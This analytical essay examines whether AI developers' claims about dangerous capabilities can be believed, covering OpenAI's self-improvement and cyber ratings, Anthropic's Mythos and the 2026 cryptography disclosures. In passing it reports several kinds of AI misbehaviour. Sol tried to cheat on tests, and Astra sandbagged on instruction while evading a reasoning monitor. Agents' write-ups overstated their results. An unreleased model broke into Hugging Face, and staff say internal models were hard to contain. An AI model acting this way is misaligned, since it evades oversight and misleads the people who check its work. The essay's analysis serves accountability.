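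| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong engineering assistant would | Fully automates AI research |

A High rating for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement requires tighter security around the model. For self-improvement, that is the only requirement. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also add safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model misbehaving on its own before using it widely inside the company. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

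A model is High in self-improvement if it has as much effect as giving each OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it either is a superhuman research agent or produces an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

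OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides the result. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system.

Critics have objected less to the High threshold for self-improvement than to the Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the High threshold "not too high", since models below it "aren't scary in this category". But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody can measure the Critical threshold, because OpenAI didn't define a generational improvement or specify how many months "several" means. It proposes that OpenAI stop when a test run by an independent body shows that a model succeeds half the time at tasks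 that would take a person two months.

### What the research intern does

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal in October 2025, predicting an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

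OpenAI supported the claim with figures on how its staff use *agents*, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and each researcher in the top 10% by usage was using more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent work for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans had worked.

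These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek similarly notes that the 3.1 figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI counted managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, and acknowledged that it was still learning how to measure the effect. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

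Task results are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, on tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Tasks of a few days, the longest in OpenAI's definition, presumably needed more help, since it found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

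OpenAI published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. By then, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, about four times as much as in August. A system that fails most two-to-four-hour tasks without help still fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, because the phrase "under human direction" in that definition allows people to step in.

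Unlike an ordinary claim to investors, OpenAI's September post argued that the law should require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a companion post about the growing dangers of faster AI progress. Pachocki asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. A company that mainly wanted officials to think its models were weak would be unlikely to have published either post.

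### How OpenAI rated its models for self-improvement

| Model | Release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
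| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes five tests for the July model. Models had to debug 41 real research experiments, write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours, and compete in data-science contests. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than earlier models but solved only some of the hard debugging problems. When improving another model, it often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

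METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, also examined Sol. It detected so many attempts by Sol to cheat on its software tasks that it didn't consider the resulting score robust. Using other results and information from OpenAI, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement concerns the Critical threshold and provides little evidence of whether Sol was as useful as a mid-career engineer.

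OpenAI used the same five tests for Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 problems. The original bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI called the score a meaningful improvement that was still below its "indicative threshold" for High. Its written explanation doesn't give that threshold as a number, although the card gives a numerical threshold for each of the four High-level biology tests. OpenAI had included an outside evaluation of Sol's ability to improve AI, but it didn't include one for Astra.

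OpenAI raised its rating eleven weeks later. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High threshold from those included only for information, a distinction the company had not made for self-improvement in September. The card also adds an analysis of how self-improvement could cause harm, which Mowshowitz covers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a section-by-section review of the card.

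### Whether the milestone contradicts the rating

The two September claims are compatible on the definitions alone. An intern that completes well-defined tasks with supervision is less useful than a highly capable mid-career engineer. OpenAI also said only that it had such a system, whereas a model reaches the High threshold by having a large effect on every researcher's work. The usage figures end in mid-August, when OpenAI was still restricting Astra internally, so they probably mostly reflect earlier models' work.

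OpenAI's usage figures make the comparison closer than the words "intern" and "engineer" suggest. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so if an agent-workday were worth about a third of an engineer's, the average researcher would have the equivalent of a full-time engineering assistant. That average wouldn't be enough to reach the threshold, which refers to every researcher, and use was very uneven. But the rating depends heavily on how much useful work an agent does in a day, and OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of that.

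The November figures suggest the answer in September was well under a full engineer. A mid-career engineer should complete far more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. But agents could make up for some of their failures by running in large numbers and working quickly, so the success rate doesn't settle the question either.

OpenAI had defined the High threshold by the model's impact on its researchers, but it explained Astra's rating with scores on five sets of test problems. Three days later, it published a detailed account of how agents were affecting its researchers' work. It could have included that evidence in the system card and said why the effect fell short of giving every researcher an engineer. Outsiders could then have disputed the reasoning. The rating looks plausible, but it is hard to check without that evidence and reasoning.

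OpenAI also had little to gain directly from rating Astra too low for self-improvement. A High rating would have required only High-standard security, which Astra already needed because of its biology and cybersecurity ratings. OpenAI might still have wanted to avoid alarming officials, but it then gave GPT-6.2 Astra the High rating in November. The incentive to underrate a model will be much stronger near the Critical threshold, where the framework requires OpenAI to halt development.

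### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's remarks about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) are harder to reconcile with Astra's rating. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model likely marked the start of AGI, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

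OpenAI was thus suggesting that Astra could outperform people at most valuable work on the same day that it rated the model as less helpful to its own researchers than a mid-career engineer. Both could be true if research engineering is among the minority of jobs that humans still do better. But much of that job is coding, one of AI's strongest skills, so it would be strange if a system could replace most accountants and lawyers before it could help an AI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer could.

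Brockman's phrase is probably closer to puffery than to a factual claim, since an "era" can begin before any system meets the definition of AGI. It also did not commit OpenAI to anything, because none of the framework's thresholds refer to AGI.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of novel problem-solving called ARC-AGI-3, found that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The foundation's Greg Kamradt called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The result is good outside evidence that Astra was a large advance, and it supports OpenAI's claim to have built an unusually capable model, but the test doesn't measure most kinds of paid work.

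### Epoch's test of research automation

A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how far an automated intern can be from an automated researcher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked models to invent a new training method and compared the results with a recent method developed by humans. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

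Inventing a method is much more open-ended than the well-defined tasks in OpenAI's definition, so Epoch's results don't contradict the milestone. But they are evidence against reading it as a sign that OpenAI had nearly automated research by the summer. They also fit OpenAI's finding that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

Epoch found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. A company that relied on agents' own reports would therefore overestimate what the agents had achieved, even if no one meant to mislead. OpenAI's restriction to tasks with a known outcome reduces this risk but excludes tasks whose results are hard to judge, which agents may handle worst.

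### Weak tests and unexplained conclusions

OpenAI's unexplained threshold for debugging is an example of a wider problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI rated o3 below High for all three abilities, although the model matched or beat human experts on several of its biology tests. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, but the scores it published came from multiple-choice tests with no human results for comparison.

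Stein-Perlman also accused developers of weak elicitation, and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how much it mattered. Elicitation can make a large difference. When Meta's researchers tested models on exploiting a common type of software flaw, the best score was 5%. In 2024, Google researchers working on a system called Project Naptime raised it to 100% by giving models better tools and more attempts. That gap is wider than the one between Larch's 22% and 76%, and neither group of researchers had an obvious reason to flatter or belittle the models.

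OpenAI's reports have improved in some of these respects. In the Astra card, OpenAI compared the model with human experts on all four of its High-level biology tests and explained how it handled refusals. Astra declines to answer many dangerous questions, which lowers its score even when it could answer correctly. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra exceeded it depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, and OpenAI used the higher score.

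The company also tested a version of Astra without the usual refusal training for some Critical-level biology skills. It acknowledged that its results were a lower bound on what the model could do, and it let outside organisations run their own biology and cybersecurity tests. These steps address the 2025 criticism better than the o3 report did.

OpenAI's thresholds for Critical biology remain provisional. It set them with help from a survey of 14 outside experts and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. It also retired an older test in which models had to pick the one working protein from a set of five without being told how many worked. Some versions of the model had inferred that there was only one from the phrase "single_true" in the test's settings.

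A newer problem is that a model could deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same kind of monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did, so the company could publish an understated rating in good faith.

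### Ratings that went beyond the evidence

Developers sometimes rate their models higher than they have to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four High-level biology tests, but OpenAI thought that two of those three might have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies might eventually overturn the rating.

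A precautionary rating in biology is fairly good evidence of candour, because it has drawbacks for OpenAI and brings in little business. Few customers will pay more for a model that can help make a pathogen, and the safeguards get in the way of honest biologists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused about 5% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

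In early August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts then set the model to attack widely used software without guidance. After 29 hours Astra had broken into a browser, but the experts found this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. It also found a way to take control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

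Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. None of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. The Critical threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI did not use Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell just short of this threshold, although it could have.

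### What the Critical rating cost OpenAI

OpenAI's research slowed sharply in the summer of 2026, partly because in July one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) on the latest models intended for release. The pause began before August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical.

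The August finding brought further restrictions on Astra specifically. OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure systems and began monitoring every use of it with tools, even outside training. In the following week, the computing power that researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but they moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%, so the rating delayed work on Astra but hardly reduced the amount of AI research OpenAI was doing.

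Monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, and the company extended a similar system to customers who use Astra with tools. On August 18, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. OpenAI attributed that delay to its wider safety concerns, so it's unclear how much of the delay was due to the Critical rating.

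Before the launch, OpenAI also said that it would offer advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers at first, and then to approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a software flaw, compared with 92% in Daybreak Blue. Security firms outside the programme could therefore make little use of one of the model's most valuable skills.

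### What OpenAI gained from it

OpenAI promoted the same skill in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which listed cybersecurity among the fields in which the model led the world and reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in browser software. OpenAI warned in the system card that the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about those flaws in training. After failing to exploit one flaw as instructed, Astra had used a different one that it recalled from training. The announcement's opening summary gave the perfect score without the warning.

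In this case the more cautious account of Astra's ability was in the safety document, which fits the simple picture. But the difference was small, because Astra still did far better than Sol when OpenAI tested it on flaws that became public only after its training data ended. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the testing. OpenAI could accurately give customers and officials the same account, and both would conclude from it that Astra was very good at breaking into computers.

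The Critical rating is therefore a weaker *statement against interest*, a claim that could hurt the speaker with its audience, than it first appears. It may have worried officials while also advertising the model to buyers of cyberdefence. The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra has less obvious appeal to customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on cybersecurity but none on self-improvement. Investors might still be pleased to learn that OpenAI's models can speed up its research.

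The rating also disrupted OpenAI's work less than the framework had led outsiders to expect. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It released Astra 27 days after finding that the model might be Critical, and in the meantime it continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, since the framework doesn't set a minimum length for a halt. But OpenAI also decided whether those safeguards were adequate. By mid-August it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its next Critical model may face a different rule.

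## Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings: claims with the evidence withheld

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale less than a month after finding that it might be Critical for cybersecurity, so customers could soon check some of the company's claims about it. Outsiders could check much less of what Anthropic said about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but did not offer to the general public. Anthropic described the model as unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Such a claim can both impress investors and alarm officials while the company withholds most of the evidence.

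### An earlier case: GPT-2

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose. It withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer-science graduates had built and published their own model of the same size.

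Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had no commercial product to promote, although Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. The feared misuse didn't appear within nine months, which is some evidence that OpenAI overestimated how likely people were to misuse the model. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI exaggerated what the model could do, since anyone could try the smaller versions.

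### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic made claims about software flaws, which programmers can check. On April 7 it announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model to find and fix flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). The eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in usage credits, according to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026).

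Anthropic's central claim was that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company argued that the software industry needed time to prepare before such abilities became common. On the day of the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

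Anthropic described in detail a few flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It kept most of the others secret because they were still open to attack. For some of these it published *hashes*, short strings of characters computed from its full reports. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April, though not that the report is correct.

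The company also published test scores. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a set of security tasks, compared with 66.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. DataNorth also reported that Mythos could turn 72.4% of the vulnerabilities it identified into working attacks.

Anthropic's result was narrower than DataNorth's summary suggested. A reader of the summary would have thought that Mythos could exploit almost three quarters of whatever it found. Anthropic's researchers had given the model an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of the real browser's important defences. The model produced a full attack in 72.4% of attempts, nearly always using the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. When the researchers removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic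 had published both figures, so a careful reader could see the limits of the result.

### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had early access to Mythos Preview. In April it reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

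Mozilla provided a more practical test. A single new version of Firefox included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. A few months earlier, Mozilla had fixed 22 found by Opus 4.6. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but its own engineers had to repair the flaws, so they had little reason to count any that weren't real.

AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI tools, found that much smaller models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE gave those models the relevant piece of code, whereas Mythos had to search large programs, which is most of the work of finding such flaws. Still, the result suggests that a patient attacker with cheap models and good software for directing them might have come closer to matching Mythos than Anthropic's announcement implied.

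The outside evidence supports a large advance in finding flaws. It offers less support for the total of "thousands", because outsiders could confirm those flaws only as companies repaired them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Critics thought Anthropic was building interest before selling shares to the public. The same week, the company disclosed that its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. Anthropic had gone public by late November.

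There is moderately good evidence that the announcement was not purely marketing. If it had mainly been marketing, outsiders should have been disappointed when they tried the model, but the British institute and Mozilla were not. Anthropic should also have lifted the restrictions once they had served their purpose. Instead, it later divided the Glasswing programme into three levels of access, and in November it was still asking security teams to apply for Mythos. However, the company hasn't been public for long.

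Some critics suspected instead that Mythos wasn't ready for sale and that Anthropic had presented a delay as a sacrifice. If they were right, a general release should have followed once the product was ready. In November, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale, describing it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The release doesn't settle the argument, because Anthropic would have needed time both to build the safeguards and to prepare an expensive model for millions of users.

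Anthropic's defenders reply that the company gave up sales by restricting Mythos. It seems very likely that some customers wanted to buy the model and couldn't, given how fast revenue was growing, but how much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud service offered the model to approved organisations from the first day, so Anthropic still had some customers for it. A shortage of computing power would have limited sales anyway, and the publicity probably helped to sell Anthropic's other models. Restricting Mythos was therefore a statement against interest, though it may not have cost Anthropic much.

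Farrell and Gibbons's mutual discipline may not have applied either. If Anthropic expected investors to admire Mythos and officials to respect the company's warning, it had a reason to make the same announcement about a weaker model. In that case, the announcement alone is weak evidence, and almost all the reason to believe it comes from the outside tests and the repaired software.

### The charge that warnings serve to shape regulation

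In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

If he was right, Anthropic should favour rules that burden its challengers more than itself. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 fits that prediction poorly, because the law's heaviest duties fall on large developers such as Anthropic.

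Federal oversight of unreleased models fits the charge somewhat better. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Such reviews hurt the developers whose models are held up, but a large company that already deals with the NSA would probably cope with a secret review better than a newcomer.

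Sacks's charge is about motive, so evidence that the danger is real can't refute it. A company can give an accurate warning and still hope to profit from the rules that follow. Such evidence can refute the stronger claim that developers are inventing the dangers, and in December 2026 the government's codebreakers repeated a warning AI companies had already given.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about cryptography

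Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of those problems, so engineers have been moving slowly to *post-quantum* methods, which rely on different mathematics.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. The main statements came in this order:

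| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | Unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards |
| December 2 | NSA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use |
| December 2 | NSA and two other federal bodies | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies | Organisations should upgrade as soon as possible |
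| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new and valid |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their researchers had made the discoveries |

In the December 5 statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the federal standards agency. The findings were unrelated to Anthropic's paper of November 30.

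The companies did not name the affected algorithms or the models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They gave no estimate of the computing power an attack would need. The obvious reason for secrecy is that a published method would help attackers before defenders could upgrade. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

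Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". VandeHei reports that these private conversations began in the summer and that both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it's unclear whether all of them did.

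These private reports are better evidence of sincerity than anything the companies said in public. No investors were listening, and the officials who heard the claim could ask the companies to stop, and did. Anthropic also went public while the findings were still secret. That was a good opportunity to impress investors with its unreleased models, but Anthropic apparently didn't use it. However, VandeHei's account doesn't identify its sources, and the companies may have hoped to earn the government's goodwill.

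The joint statement is also partly self-interested. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Officials had recently asked both companies to pause such research, so they would have good reason to cite this view.

### Conflicting messages from the NSA

The NSA gave different impressions to different audiences. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts the agency's two notices of December 2. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information in the notice it signed alone, but found no immediate and widespread threat in the one it signed with two other federal bodies.

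Both can be true, because the first notice was for people who run the government's most sensitive networks, where secrets may matter for decades. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. An ordinary bank customer has much less to fear from someone who decrypts today's payments in five years. But anyone who read only one notice would have misjudged how worried the agency was.

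Outside experts tried to infer the withheld finding from the official advice. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai also quotes, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA, another widely used method, might be safe as a temporary measure. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Prince knew more than Valsorda, but Cloudflare sells security services, and he may have been advising caution rather than describing the finding.

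Anthropic published its November 30 paper, and within days independent cryptographers could say that the attack wasn't practical. They couldn't judge the more serious claim in the same way.

### How much Britain's confirmation adds

An outsider can get some of the benefit of seeing secret evidence by relying on an expert who has seen it. The size of that benefit depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more likely the expert is to make a statement if the claim is true than if it is false.

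Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI companies have found a serious weakness in common cryptography, and the companies then announce that they have. If they would be three times as likely to announce this when it was true as when it was false, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. An expert agency then examines the evidence and confirms the finding. If the agency would confirm 90% of true findings and 5% of false ones, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 18, and the probability rises to 93%.

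With these invented numbers, a second agency that independently checked the work with the same accuracy would raise the probability from 93% to 99.6%. If it only passed on the first agency's conclusion, the probability would stay at 93%.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use but wouldn't identify them, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA.

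Martin doesn't report whether British experts had checked the mathematics. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which employs many people who could check it, and Whitehouse would have taken a risk by calling the discovery valid if none of them had. The NCSC's confirmation therefore probably adds something to the NSA's, but less than a fully separate check would. The British prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), but its agreement adds very little because it presumably relied on the same experts.

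The NSA's warning is persuasive partly because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and could have tried to keep a useful weakness quiet. The government has some interest in promoting American AI, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked cooperation with the companies to "America's commercial leadership" on December 5. But the NSA would hardly tell the operators of secret networks to rush an expensive upgrade just to promote AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also acted on their own claims, at some expense, by moving up their switch to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027.

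Neither agency confirmed how much of the work AI did. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their *researchers* had found the weaknesses while testing models, which could describe a model that produced the whole attack from a short request or a team of cryptographers who used a model for months. An official can be certain that the mathematics is right without knowing which is closer to the truth. The confirmation should therefore raise outsiders' confidence that the weaknesses are real much more than their estimate of the models' abilities, which investors in the two companies would want to know.

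### How markets reacted

Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so traders had reason to worry. On December 3 the price fell by almost 14% to its lowest level since August 2024, before recovering to $52,838, still down 10.6% (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). By December 5 it was about $43,300, more than a quarter below its price before the December 3 fall. It rose to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

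MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns* (2026) reported that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. The wider American market fell slightly, but investors were also worried about interest rates and Nvidia. The movements in bitcoin and security shares show that investors took the warning seriously. They aren't further evidence that it was correct, because traders had seen the same public statements as everyone else. The response to the joint statement was brief, which makes sense because bitcoin's owners needed to know whether the weakness affected their signatures, and Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't told them.

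### Models kept inside companies

The cryptography findings came from models that outsiders couldn't use. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article from November 24, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates to her. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

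An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

Neither company, as Mills quotes them, disputed that its internal models were much stronger, and they had little reason to, since the claim would please investors. The employees' fears about control are harder to explain as promotion. News that a company can't contain its own models threatens its sales and the savings of employees who own shares. But two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands the two companies employ, and the most worried are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter.

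Outsiders can sometimes judge an internal model by what it produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from it how often the model fails or how it would behave if someone asked it to attack a bank.

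Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose regular reports on such models. Their proposal covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or training other models, even if some outsiders can use them too. Developers would report on capabilities, use, safeguards and internal rules. For capabilities, they would disclose:

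- how the internal model is related to the company's public ones
- its scores on a few public tests of research and programming ability
- how much of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it
- any large advance over public models in areas such as cyberattack

Developers would publish test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues cite Mythos as a precedent because Anthropic published detailed scores and described the advance in cybersecurity without releasing the model. Anthropic also reported that its staff had become four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

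News of a training run could reveal a company's research strategy, and evidence that one developer had moved much of its computing power to internal research might push others to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that developers give sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and release some of them publicly after a short delay. The most sensitive information could stay confidential, with only a summary made public.

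These are good reasons, but a developer could still emphasise danger in its confidential report and progress in its funding pitch. If it had to publish the report eventually, it would have to write it knowing that investors would read it. The developer could also publish a hash of the report on the day it submits it, as Anthropic did with its vulnerability reports, so that readers could later check that the text hadn't changed. Anthropic and OpenAI published no hash with their joint statement on cryptography.

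The developers would still choose how hard to test their models, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models may be outgrowing the suggested tests. The length of the delay also matters, because a company that reports privately in September and publishes in December could sell shares in between to buyers who knew less about its best models than the regulator did.

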